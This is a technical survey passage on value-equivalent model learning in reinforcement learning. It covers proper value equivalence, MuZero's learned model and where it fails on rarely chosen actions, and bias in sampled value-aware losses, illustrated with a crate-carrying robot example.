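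The model that plans well assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs 40 per cent of the time. It also predicts that action a leads to state 3 half the time, when it never does. These errors don't affect the value of any policy, but they would matter to someone using the model to estimate how often the system enters state 3.

In most applications the planner can represent only some value functions, which suggests requiring the model to be accurate only for those. If the planner represents them as linear combinations of fixed features, a model that correctly predicts the average of each feature over the next states is as good for that planner as the true one. *VPFlow* (2026) applies the principle to learning to reach goals from previously recorded data. Its value function depends on both the state and the goal, and two predicted states count as equivalent if they have the same value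 for that goal. A prediction therefore need only lie on the correct level set, the set of all states with that value. For a robot heading for a door, a spot in an open corridor could be interchangeable with one at the top of a staircase if both have the same value.

### Comparisons with maximum likelihood

Grimm and colleagues tested the value-equivalence principle on three small tasks. In four rooms, an agent crosses a grid of 68 squares to reach a corner. In catch, which has 250 states, it moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. The third task was cart-pole. For each task, they recorded a million transitions under random actions, then fitted some models with the value-equivalence loss and others by maximum likelihood. They planned with each model and measured how well the resulting policy performed in the true environment.

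In four rooms and catch, restricting the rank of the transition matrices limited the models' capacity. A model of rank r in effect assigns each state probabilistically to one of r categories, each with a single distribution over next states. In cart-pole, both models were neural networks with a similar restriction on their layers, and the conventional one was trained to minimize the squared error of its next-state predictions.

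In one set of experiments, on four rooms and catch, the fitted functions were the value functions of randomly generated policies. Value equivalence gave better policies than maximum likelihood in every comparison shown in the main paper, especially when the rank was low. The comparison somewhat favours value equivalence, because the researchers computed those value functions exactly from the true environment and they were not available to maximum likelihood.

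Another set of experiments did not have this advantage. For catch, the functions were the planner's own features, which grouped similar states into clusters. For cart-pole, they were randomly initialised neural networks. A fixed collection of such networks had to be large to work well, so Grimm and colleagues drew five new ones at every training step. Value equivalence again did better in most comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. Even functions unrelated to the task's rewards were therefore useful, as long as they resembled the functions the planner could represent.

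With a million transitions and at most 250 states in the tabular tasks, data were plentiful, so these experiments mostly tested the effect of limited capacity. They show little about what happens when the data miss something important. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes such a case, in which the transition model was a program. Its predictions were correct to within 10⁻⁹ on the test data, but planning with it achieved almost none of the attainable return. The program lacked one of the environment's rules, and the test data included no situation where that rule applied. Changing the loss would not have helped, because reweighting the recorded transitions cannot supply a rule that none of them involves.

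### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 theory requires a choice of functions as well as policies. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that requires only a choice of policies. The paper first defines two models as order-k equivalent if k successive Bellman updates give the same result in both, for every chosen policy and function.

When k is greater than 1, a model can be order-k equivalent even if its individual steps are wrong. For example, suppose a shuttle alternates between two stops, A and B, with no choice of action, and earns 1 each time it leaves A. With γ = 0.9, its value is 5.26 at A and 4.74 at B. Suppose that in the model the shuttle never moves, and earns 0.526 per step at A or 0.474 per step at B. Starting from A, two steps earn 1 in the environment and 0.526 + 0.9 × 0.526 = 1 in the model, and both end at A. The calculation for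 B works the same way. The model is therefore order-2 equivalent for every function, although its single-step updates are wrong. It is also equivalent for any other even number of steps, but not for three. In general, order-k equivalence implies equivalence for every multiple of k if the set of functions is closed under Bellman updates.

As k grows, repeated updates converge to the policy's value function whatever function they start from. Grimm and colleagues call the limiting case proper value equivalence. Two models are properly value equivalent for a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value function in both. The shuttle has only one policy, so the stationary model is properly value equivalent for all policies. But in that model a shuttle that starts at A never visits B, so the model would never predict an accident if B were the dangerous stop.

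It takes only one condition per policy to ensure proper value equivalence. Let v_π be the true value function of policy π, and suppose that a single update in the model leaves it unchanged:

T̃_π v_π = v_π

If a model's Bellman operator for a policy π leaves the policy's true value function v_π unchanged, then v_π is also the policy's value function in the model, because the operator leaves only one function unchanged. For each policy, the model therefore has to match the true Bellman update only on that policy's own value function, and may be wrong about the update of every other function.

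In the crate example, a policy chooses one speed for a steady load and one for a wobbling load, so there are four policies that matter. The altered model changes only the outcome of slow driving with a wobbling load, and it is properly value equivalent for three of the four policies. It gives correct values to the careful policy and to the two policies that drive fast with a wobbling load, because those two never use the altered probabilities. For the fourth policy, always driving slowly, it predicts a value of 10 from a wobbling load, while the true value is 9.1.

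The same argument applies to failure, since a failure probability is also a value function. Let h be the discounted probability of a drop under some policy. If the model gives the correct chance of a drop on the next step and the correct expected value of h after that step, then h is also the failure probability in the model. Fitting both in every state corrects the crate model in which a steady load never wobbled.

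### Why the surviving models still give an optimal policy

A model that is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies (those that choose a single action in each state) always leads to an optimal policy. To prove this, let π* be the best deterministic policy in the environment and π̃ the best one in the model. If π̃ were not optimal in the environment, π* would have a higher value than π̃ in some state. Both policies have the same values in the model as in the environment, so π* would also have a higher value in the model. This contradicts the definition of π̃ as the best deterministic policy in the model.

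The proof compares total values without using the next state. Many models meet the theorem's condition because different transition probabilities, or different combinations of rewards and transitions, can produce the same totals. The theorem requires those totals to be right for every deterministic policy. There are 1,024 such policies for 10 states and 2 actions, and about 4 × 10⁶² for 104 states and 4 actions. Leaving out even one removes the general guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy. The altered crate model gets one policy's value wrong and still gives the right plan, but only because 10 is well below the value of the careful policy. Practical systems check far fewer policies, and MuZero's loss corresponds to a single policy at any one time.

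The set of policies need not include randomised ones. Grimm and colleagues give an example of a model that has the correct values for all deterministic policies but not for one that chooses actions at random. Omitting randomised policies makes the set of equivalent models larger, which should help a small model. They tested this on a version of four rooms with 104 states, where a move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. As they reduced the permitted rank of the models, those fitted to deterministic policies led to better plans than those fitted to randomised ones.

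In another test in the same environment, Grimm and colleagues trained 120 randomly initialised models for each of several values of k. The final models were close together for k = 1, more spread out for larger k, and most spread out for proper value equivalence. The region of models that planned well grew in the same way. When they ran the optimal policy in one of the properly equivalent models, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid does not allow. Such errors have to balance out in the values, but someone who used this model to predict the agent's route would often get a path that no agent could follow.

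In an equivalent model, a variable with no effect on the values can behave in any way. Suppose the state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in the set depends only on x. Grimm and colleagues construct an equivalent model by keeping the probabilities of the next x and setting the next y to any fixed value. Every average of the values stays the same because the values do not depend on y. In the crate example, y could be the warning lamp, and a model in which the lamp is always lit would be properly value equivalent to one in which it alternates.

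That result depends on which policies are in the set. If a policy drives slowly when the lamp is lit and fast when it is not, its value depends on the lamp. From a steady load and a lit lamp, the policy's true value is about 14.2, but in a model where the lamp stays lit, the robot drives slowly forever and the value is 10. Adding this policy to the set therefore rules out that model, even though the lamp doesn't help in choosing a good policy.

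A properly value-equivalent model does not have to preserve every distinction between states, even when the set contains every policy. We can divide the dropped state into two, one where the crates have landed on the floor and one where they have landed on somebody's foot. If both end the task with no further reward, every policy has a value of zero in both. A model can then assign all drops to the floor and still be properly value equivalent for all policies. Its predicted injury rate will be zero, even though its total drop probability may be right and its plans will be optimal for the given reward.

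### Approximate value equivalence

Models with limited capacity usually cannot satisfy these conditions exactly. Grimm and colleagues therefore allow the result of k updates to be wrong by up to ε in any state. They also allow for errors in the value functions themselves, because a learning agent has only estimates of them. If a model meets the tolerance for an estimate of every policy's value function, and each estimate is within δ of the true function, then the best policy in the model falls short of the optimum by at most

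2(ε + 2γᵏδ) / (1 − γᵏ)

The δ term has a factor of 2 because replacing the estimate with the true value function can change the result by γᵏδ in the environment and by the same amount in the model.

When γ = 0.99, k = 1 and ε = 0.01, and the value functions are exact, the loss is at most 2, compared with a bound of 200 for a model that is accurate only at the optimal value function. The improvement comes from the much stronger assumption that the model is accurate at every policy's value function, including that of the policy produced by planning with it. Errors in choosing actions therefore cannot accumulate in the same way.

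If the value estimates are also wrong by up to 0.01, the bound rises to about 6. Using more updates reduces the effect of those errors. One-step errors of 0.01 can add up to about 0.4 over 50 updates, but the bound with k = 50 and ε = 0.4 is only about 2.1.

When the chosen functions do not cover the value functions of all policies, the general bound includes an extra term that grows with the distance between the least well covered value function and the nearest permitted combination of the chosen functions. Adding functions reduces this distance, but it also gives the model more conditions to satisfy, so ε tends to rise. Grimm and colleagues measured this trade-off in the four-rooms environment, with up to 19 random functions and model ranks from 1 to 101. In part of the low-rank range, models fitted to fewer functions gave better policies.

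This complicates the remedy for the missing failures in the example with G, M and F, because adding the failure indicator to the loss may take capacity away from predicting reward. The four-rooms experiment used random functions, so it doesn't show how much capacity a single well-chosen safety function would take. For some models, adding the indicator doesn't help. A model that must predict just one of the three states has a failure probability of either 0 or 1, so it is off by 0.5 whichever state it predicts.

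### Choosing how much to model

The theory so far takes the model class and the tolerance as given. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, let the tolerance determine how much an agent tries to learn. They start from posterior sampling, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments. For each episode, it draws one at random from this distribution, follows the best policy for it, and updates the distribution with what it observes. This explores efficiently, but the agent keeps trying to learn everything about the environment, including details that barely affect the reward.

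Their example is an environment made of many smaller ones that run side by side and respond to the same actions. The rewards in the nth of these lie between 0 and 1/n. An agent could do nearly as well by learning the first few and ignoring the rest, but ordinary posterior sampling does not know when to stop. Value-equivalent sampling instead aims at a simplified environment, which it recomputes for every episode:

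1. Using the current distribution over environments, find the random simplification that keeps the least information about the true environment, subject to an average distortion of at most D.
2. Draw an environment from the distribution, and then draw a simplified version of it.
3. Follow the best policy of the simplified version for one episode.
4. Update the distribution over true environments with the observed states and rewards.

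The distortion between two environments is the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates, over all chosen policies, functions and states. Setting the distortion limit D to 0 requires exact value equivalence, and a larger D allows more compression. Choosing fewer policies or functions also reduces the information the simplification has to keep, in line with the dimension count.

Arumugam and Van Roy bound the expected regret over K episodes of H steps by

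√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D

where R(D) is the least information that a simplification with distortion D has to keep, and Γ limits the squared regret that the agent incurs per unit of information gained. The first term is the cost of learning the simplified environment, and the average cost per episode shrinks as K grows. The other term is the permanent cost of having simplified. With episodes of 10 steps and Bellman errors of 0.005, so that √D = 0.005, it comes to at most 0.1 per episode, out of a maximum reward of 10. A designer who knows the agent's capacity instead of the acceptable loss can fix the amount of information and use the smallest distortion that it permits.

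With finitely many states and exact equivalence, their learning bound grows in proportion to the number of states. They obtained a better bound, which grows with the square root of that number, by measuring distortion only through the optimal value of each action. There are far fewer of these values than entries in a full table of transition probabilities. They also determine less about the environment, since two environments with the same optimal action values can differ in the values of all other policies.

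What the method discards depends on the reward. If one of the small environments recorded near misses between the robot and people, and contributed at most a thousandth of a unit of reward, the method would discard it among the first. A designer could prevent this by adding a function for near misses to the distortion measure, but this would increase the amount of information to learn.

The regret bound assumes that a finite Γ exists for all episodes, which Arumugam and Van Roy did not prove. They also left open how to compute the simplification for high-dimensional problems such as control from camera images.

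## What MuZero's latent model predicts and where it fails

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, which had mastered Go, chess and shogi but needed a simulator of each game to look ahead. MuZero learns a model to use in place of the simulator. It trains this model mainly on its current policy, so it does not meet the condition of the theorem on optimal planning, which requires correct values for every deterministic policy. Other researchers have since measured how accurate the model is, both for the actions MuZero prefers and for those it would rarely choose.

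### Three networks

MuZero consists of three neural networks:

1. The encoder turns recent observations, such as the last 32 screen images of an Atari game, into a hidden state.
2. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
3. The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy, which is a probability for each action.

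After encoding the current situation once, MuZero can apply the dynamics network repeatedly to a sequence of imagined actions. Unrolling the model in this way produces a chain of hidden states, each with a reward, a value and a policy, without further observations.

MuZero trains its hidden states only to support predictions of rewards, values and policies. Training does not require a hidden state to resemble a board or a screen, or even to match the hidden state that the encoder would produce from the real observation at that moment.

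The dynamics network is also deterministic. Suppose MuZero controlled the crate robot. When the robot drives fast with a steady load, the load stays steady with probability 0.9 and wobbles with probability 0.1, but the dynamics network outputs one hidden state for both cases. Under the careful policy the two cases are worth 17.8 and 15.5, and training pulls the value of the single hidden state towards their average of about 17.6. The hidden state may also contain a usable record of the 10 per cent chance of a wobble, depending on whether later predictions benefit from it.

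### What the loss compares

Training starts from a recorded stretch of play. The encoder processes the observations up to some time t, and the dynamics network then unrolls for K steps along the actions that MuZero actually took. Schrittwieser and colleagues always used K = 5. At each step, the loss compares three predictions with three targets:

- The target for the reward is the reward that the environment paid.
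- The target for the policy is the policy that MuZero's search recommended at that point.
- The target for the value combines the next n rewards with the search's value estimate n steps later.

If u is the observed reward and ν the search's value estimate, the value target is

z_t = u_{t+1} + γ u_{t+2} + … + γ^(n−1) u_{t+n} + γⁿ ν_{t+n}

The value target used n = 10 in Atari games and the final result in board games. The full loss sums the three errors over all the unrolled steps and adds a small penalty on large weights. One gradient calculation adjusts all three networks together, so the dynamics network learns only what helps the later predictions.

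MuZero's model is therefore trained to predict rewards, values and search policies for a few steps ahead, along the recorded actions. Later observations affect the loss only through the rewards and search results that came with them. If the crate robot's reward were metres travelled, the model would again not be trained to predict the probability of a drop.

Earlier work had also fitted hidden models to values. In *The Predictron*, Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) trained an abstract model with its own internal rewards and discounts so that the totals matched observed returns. The Predictron had no actions, so it could predict values but not choose between policies. *Value Prediction Network* (2017) added options, which are courses of action that may last several steps, and planned by looking ahead over predicted rewards and values. Schrittwieser and colleagues call value prediction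 networks perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero, which added a predicted policy to guide the search. MuZero's loss contains only the reward of the game, whereas the Predictron was trained on many artificial rewards at once. In a simulated game of pool, it predicted 14 kinds of event for each of four balls, such as a collision or the ball entering a particular pocket. It used five discount factors for each event, which gave 280 value functions in total. Silver and colleagues suggested that such rewards could encode any event an agent might care about, including staying alive.

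### The tree search and its policy prior

MuZero chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures from the current hidden state. It repeats three stages:

1. Selection: starting from the root of the tree, follow the action with the highest score at each node until reaching an untried action.
2. Expansion: apply the dynamics network to that action, then the prediction network to the resulting hidden state, and add the result to the tree.
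3. Backup: use the new rewards and value to update the average value of every action on the path.

The score of action a in hidden state s is

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the action's average value so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and is 0 for an untried action. N(s) counts all selections made at the node, and N(s, a) counts how often this action was selected. P is the policy prior, the probability the prediction network gives the action. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. After the simulations, MuZero samples its real action according to the visit counts at the root, which also supply the policy target for training.

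The prior strongly affects which actions the search tries. Suppose the crate robot's load is wobbling at some node in the tree, slow driving has a rescaled value of 0.8, and the prior gives it a probability of 0.99. The search will first try fast driving after about 3,400 visits to that node. With a prior of one half for each speed, it would do so after three visits. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, so the search leaves many actions unexamined. During training, MuZero adds noise to the prior at the root to keep exploring there.

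Unlike AlphaZero, which can use the rules of the game throughout its search tree, MuZero has access to the list of legal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, its search can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after the game has ended. It relies on the prediction network to give illegal moves a low probability and to keep the value constant once the game is over.

In 2019 this design matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 100, its median score was 2,041, against 1,921 for the best earlier program. In Go, the trained program matched AlphaZero, which uses a perfect simulator, even when both searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, additional search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues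 thought the learned model was probably less accurate there than in Go. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without looking ahead.

### A bound for one policy

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues connected MuZero's loss to their theory. They simplified it by using squared errors throughout, dropping the policy term and replacing the search's value estimate with the value network's own output v. Let π be the policy that collects the data, v_π its true value function, and T and T̃ its Bellman operators in the environment and the model. Their argument has three steps:

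1. The average squared error on individual samples is at least as large as the squared error of the averages, so a low loss means that the average predictions are accurate.
2. The value error before any unrolling limits the distance between v and v_π. Applying T n times shrinks that distance to at most γⁿ of its size, so if n updates barely change v, it must already be close to v_π.
3. The value error after K unrolled steps and the reward errors along the way limit the difference between K updates in the model and the corresponding updates in the environment.

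Combining these gives

‖v_π − T̃ᴷ v_π‖² ≤ C × (average loss)

If the left-hand side is zero in every state, the model is properly value equivalent for π. But the norm here is a root mean square over the states that π visits, so the bound gives little information about states that π rarely or never reaches.

The constant C can be very large. It depends on an assumption that the largest error in v is at most B times its root-mean-square error over visited states. With the settings for Atari (γ = 0.997, K = 5 and n = 10), C is about 4,800 even if B is 1, its smallest possible value. An average loss of 0.01 then guarantees only that the K-step error is below about 7. If some rare state has an error ten times the root mean square, B is at least 10 and C is at least 136,000. When outcomes are random, noise in the samples also keeps the loss above zero, even for a perfect model.

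The bound also covers only the current policy, although MuZero's stored games come from a series of recent policies, which broadens the data somewhat. To cover more policies, Grimm and colleagues added past ones to the loss. They kept 128 old copies of the policy and value outputs and trained the model to predict those value functions as well, correcting for the recorded rewards having come from the current policy. On the 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames per game and three training runs, the median score improved (p = 0.044 in a statistical test across games).

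The gain was uneven, with the average score rising in 32 games, falling in 21 and staying the same in four. In Seaquest it rose from about 27,500 to 141,700, while in Wizard of Wor it fell from 79,400 to 54,100. The experiment modestly supports the idea that more policies make a better model. Old policies are easy to add, but to find an improvement, a planner needs accurate values for policies the agent has not yet tried.

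### Accuracy for other policies

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how well trained models predict the value of such policies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole for 100,000 steps, 30 on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, for one million, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000, though their settings for Breakout list only ten random seeds. They saved copies of the networks during training.

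For a given state and sequence of actions, the value prediction error is the absolute difference between the discounted sum of rewards from the environment and the discounted sum of rewards predicted by the model. The calculation does not use the value network, so the network cannot compensate for a poor model.

The test is stricter than proper value equivalence in one respect. The model of the shuttle that never moves gets the total value right but the first reward wrong, so it would have an error on this test. However, MuZero's loss includes the reward at every unrolled step, and the main experiments stayed within the number of steps used in training (10 for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 for Breakout). The errors are therefore in a quantity that MuZero was trained to predict.

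The first experiment evaluated each agent's own policy, the easiest case for the model because that policy had collected its training data. The error was close to zero over very short horizons in all three tasks, but it grew steadily as the horizon lengthened and was already noticeable within the unrolled steps.

He and colleagues then looked at every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. For each state, they ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. This held in all three environments and at different stages of training, and it seemed to become clearer as training went on. A likely reason is that the agent's choices become more predictable, so the newer data contain fewer alternatives.

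Cart Pole shows why this matters for safety. In the standard version of the task, the reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, so the true value of an action sequence depends only on whether and when the pole falls. A large error on an unlikely sequence probably means the model has missed a fall or predicted one at the wrong time. As the agent gets better at balancing, it also records fewer falls for the model to learn from.

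No sensible policy would choose many of the sequences in that experiment. A third experiment used more realistic alternatives: the same agent's policies at other points in its training. Each saved model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later. If a model predicts a low value for a good policy, searching more thoroughly in that model will not find the policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three tasks, but the general pattern was the same.

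### Search with and without the prior

MuZero plays well despite these errors, and He and colleagues traced part of the explanation to the policy prior. They replaced the value network in the search with random play inside the model, so that the quality of the plan would depend more on the model. They then compared the usual prior with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability. The results with the learned model were as follows:

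| Task | Uniform prior | MuZero's policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Some success after training, but far below search in the true environment | Better than following the prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | Complete failure | Better than following the prior alone |
| Breakout | Complete failure | No better than following the prior alone |

The improvements in the right-hand column appeared only with enough simulations, and were small compared with what the same search achieved in the true environment. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior also hurt performance more in the learned model than in the true one, and running more simulations did not quickly fix this. This suggests that the prior does more than save time, since extra simulations should otherwise have made up for its absence.

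The prior also keeps the search close to the training data. MuZero trains it to imitate the search policy, which also chooses the actions that enter the data. Actions with a high prior are therefore mostly ones the model has been trained on often. He et al. checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. When the search used the policy prior instead of a uniform one, it visited actions in proportions closer to the policy prior, and the model's value errors on the simulated trajectories were smaller.

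This protection is a side effect of training. The prior doesn't estimate the model's error, and it can assign high probability to an action in a situation the data don't cover. Replacing the prior with a policy from another source would also remove the protection.

Anyone who uses such a model to evaluate a new policy loses the protection altogether, because the new policy chooses the actions. Suppose the crate robot learned long ago to slow down when the load wobbles, and its operator wants to evaluate a faster policy. The recent data contain hardly any fast steps with a wobbling load, so the model's prediction depends on how the network happens to generalise. The prediction could be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the robot's good record under its current policy is no evidence either way. A sensible precaution is to calculate how likely the current policy was to choose the new policy's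 actions. Where that probability is low, the operator needs trial runs or other data before relying on the model.

He and colleagues limited their conclusions to MuZero trained without auxiliary losses (additional training objectives) in fully observable, deterministic environments. They also speculated that the model may mainly help the networks represent values and policies, with little of the benefit coming from new plans. Their experiments are compatible with that explanation but did not test it separately.

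### How much the program depends on looking ahead

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, had already found that a trained MuZero often gains little from search. They removed the search from different parts of the program on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, Atari games and simulated robots. On a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and full MuZero 100, the median results were:

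| Where the agent uses full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead to compute training targets) | 46.7 |
| Computing policy targets only | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. The main exceptions were Acrobot (a simulated two-link swinging arm) and Go, where search after training was also important. Very deep search was rarely necessary, and even in Go a tree two steps deep was enough for reasonable performance. He et al. saw larger gains from search throughout training in their own agents, but they noted that the value network could account for some of the difference.

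Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which left the value network as the only learned component in use. They concluded that the value network was probably also unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes. A better transition model alone would therefore not make MuZero reliable with a different planner.

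In another test, they trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then moved them to unfamiliar mazes. Search in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then performance fell sharply. Search in the true simulator gave somewhat better results, but performance levelled off far below that of an agent trained on the new mazes. The policy and value networks had not generalised well enough to guide the search.

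### Reading the hidden states

Someone who wants to use MuZero's model for a new question may not need its reward predictions. They could train a separate detector to read a property, such as the presence of an obstacle, from the hidden state. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) found a problem that could affect such a detector. They trained MuZero, with hidden states of only four numbers, on a task in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They then plotted the hidden states for a successful run twice, first by encoding every real observation, and then by encoding only the first observation and using the dynamics network to produce the later hidden states from the same actions.

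The encoded observations and the unrolled states should describe the same events, but their paths ran through different regions of the hidden space. De Vries and colleagues repeatedly saw this mismatch in other runs and experiments. MuZero's loss allows it because the prediction network can learn to output the correct values in both regions. A detector trained only on encoded observations could therefore give meaningless output on unrolled states.

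The hidden states contained more information than the reward might suggest. The encoder largely preserved the car's position and speed, although it stretched some parts of the space and compressed others. States with similar values lay close together. Because this task has one starting region and one goal, such states are usually also a few steps apart, so the experiment cannot fully determine whether the hidden states are arranged by dynamics or by value.

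In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder along with MuZero to turn hidden states back into boards or screens for 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. For positions from recent games, the decoded boards were accurate at first but blurred after about 20 unrolled steps. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred sooner, and accuracy dropped markedly beyond the five steps used in training. The decoder also did worse on positions from the earliest training games, which the final agent no longer played.

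In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even before any unrolling. The agent averaged about 359 points, which would be hard to achieve without some information about the ball's position. The ball covers few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's reconstruction error. A decoded image without an obstacle is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state doesn't encode one, and a detector trained specifically on obstacles would be a better test.

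Guei and colleagues are more positive about planning than He and colleagues. In Go and Gomoku, playing strength kept rising with more simulations despite the model's errors. One reason is that the search averages many value estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so their average was more accurate than a single estimate. In Gomoku, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the game ended, even though the decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurred. Averaging did not help in Pong, where the errors were bounded but consistently biased in one direction. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

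The two sets of results are compatible. Guei and colleagues kept the policy prior and the value network in the search, while He and colleagues removed the value network, and sometimes the prior too, to test the model without them. Averaging also cannot correct an error that all the estimates share. If a certain kind of accident never appears in the training data, every simulated future will leave it out, and running more simulations will not fix the error.

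### What later systems added to the loss

MuZero has many descendants. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces its influence on methods for learning from less experience, from fixed data sets, in random environments and with complex sets of actions. Two additions to the loss are common in this family. A reconstruction loss trains a decoder to recover the observation from each unrolled hidden state. A consistency loss penalises the distance between the unrolled hidden state and the one the encoder produces from the real observation:

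Σ_k ‖encoded state at step k − unrolled state at step k‖²

De Vries and colleagues proposed this squared form and stopped the loss from changing the encoder's later outputs, so that the dynamics network's predictions would have to move towards them. EfficientZero, a 2021 system designed to learn Atari games from little data, used a related loss based on the similarity of the two states. Guei and colleagues report that later work, including the 2023 benchmark LightZero and a 2025 search method that accounts for uncertainty, adopted both kinds of loss as known improvements.

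Both additions train the model to fit some information about the next observation, which moves it partway back towards ordinary prediction. In direct comparisons, they have had a modest effect on play. Hamrick and colleagues found that a reconstruction loss made the model slightly more accurate without changing their overall results. When Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the two losses in Go and Breakout, they found no clear trend in playing strength, although the consistency loss made the decoded Breakout images much clearer.

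He et al. deliberately left these losses out. For their Breakout agents, they used EfficientZero's code without its improvements. They suggested that richer losses might help a model generalise when data are scarce, but left testing this to future work.

The experiments by Guei and colleagues are a partial test, since their networks were trained with a reconstruction loss and, for the Atari games, a consistency loss too. Prediction errors were still generally larger on the earliest games than on recent ones, so the added losses had not removed the dependence on familiar play. Their test differs from the one He and colleagues ran. It followed only the actions in recorded games, and it checked values by comparing the network's output after unrolling with its output for the real observation, though the latter output may itself be wrong. It did not cover all possible action sequences, rank later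 policies with earlier models, or search without the prior.

A consistency loss should make a detector more reliable on unrolled states, because it brings them closer to the states the detector was trained on. It helps less with unfamiliar actions, because the loss requires a real next observation, which is recorded only for the action the agent took.

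## Errors that arise when value losses are computed from samples

MuZero's dynamics network outputs a single hidden state for each action, even if the environment is random. Other systems use a stochastic model, which gives a probability distribution over next states, and draw samples from it. In theory, a value-aware loss for such a model compares expected values, but many programs compare the value of one sampled state with the value of one recorded state. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows when this substitution makes training select the wrong model.

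### One family of losses

Their analysis covers a family of losses with two settings, m and b. From a recorded state, the model runs for m steps and reaches a predicted state x̂_m. The record of what really happened continues for m + b steps. The loss is the average of

[V(x̂_m) − (r_m + γ r_{m+1} + … + γ^(b−1) r_{m+b−1} + γᵇ V(x_{m+b}))]²

where x_j is the real state at step j and r_j is the reward earned there. The expression in round brackets is the target, which training treats as a fixed number. With b = 0 it contains no rewards and is simply V(x_m).

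| m | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 | Iterative VAML, with one sample from the model |
| 1 or more | 1 or more | MuZero's value loss |
| 0 | 1 or more | Ordinary value learning without a model |

A loss computed from samples is a substitute for the loss the designer wants to minimise. It is calibrated if, with unlimited data, every model that minimises it also minimises the intended loss, provided the model class can represent the right answers. For model learning, the intended loss is the squared error in the expected value of the next state. An uncalibrated loss can be lowest for a model that gets this expected value wrong, even with unlimited data.

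### Why a sampled loss favours too little randomness

Take m = 1 and b = 0. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the next state's value in the environment, and μ̂ and σ̂² the same quantities in the model. The difference between the two sampled values has three parts: the model sample's deviation from μ̂, the gap μ̂ − μ, and the recorded sample's deviation from μ. The two deviations are independent and average zero, so the cross terms vanish when we square the difference and take the average. This leaves

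(μ̂ − μ)² + σ̂² + σ²

The first term is the intended loss, and σ² is the same for every model. The σ̂² term causes the problem, because a model can lower the loss by becoming less random, even if this makes its mean worse.

The crate robot shows how far this can go. When it drives slowly with a wobbling load, the next state is a steady load, worth 17.8, with probability 0.9, or a dropped load, worth 0, with probability 0.1. Compare the correct model with one that always predicts a steady load:

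| Drop probability in the model | (μ̂ − μ)² | σ̂² | σ² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 57.3 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 28.7 | 31.9 |

The model that never drops the crates has a much lower loss than the correct one. With only two outcomes, the average loss is the squared gap between their values times the chance that the model's sample differs from the environment's. The loss is therefore lowest for a model that always predicts the more likely outcome, however bad the other one is.

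Sampling also gives value-equivalent models different losses. In the earlier example with outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0, the environment gave 10 or 0 with equal probability, and a model that always predicted 5 was value equivalent to it. The sampled loss is 50 for the true probabilities and 25 for the model that always predicts 5, so minimizing this loss selects the model that never predicts the outcome worth 0.

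Averaging the values of k model samples before squaring reduces the extra term to σ̂²/k. For the wobbling load, the drop probability that minimizes the loss is still 0 with five samples. It rises to 0.056 with ten and 0.096 with a hundred, slowly approaching the true value of 0.1.

### Correcting the model loss

A similar problem is well known in value learning, where the variance comes from the environment. Removing it there requires two independent next states from the same starting state, which recorded experience rarely contains. Here the variance comes from the model, and a program can sample the model as often as it likes. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues therefore estimate the variance and subtract it:

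corrected loss = (average of V over k model samples − V(x′))² − s²/k

where x′ is the recorded next state and s² is the usual sample variance of the k values, with k − 1 in the denominator. At least two samples are necessary. On average the corrected loss equals (μ̂ − μ)² + σ², so for the wobbling load it is lowest at the true drop probability of 0.1.

This version follows the paper's proof. The formula in the main text subtracts the right amount only for k = 2 samples. With four samples, it would subtract three times the right amount, which would reward unnecessary randomness.

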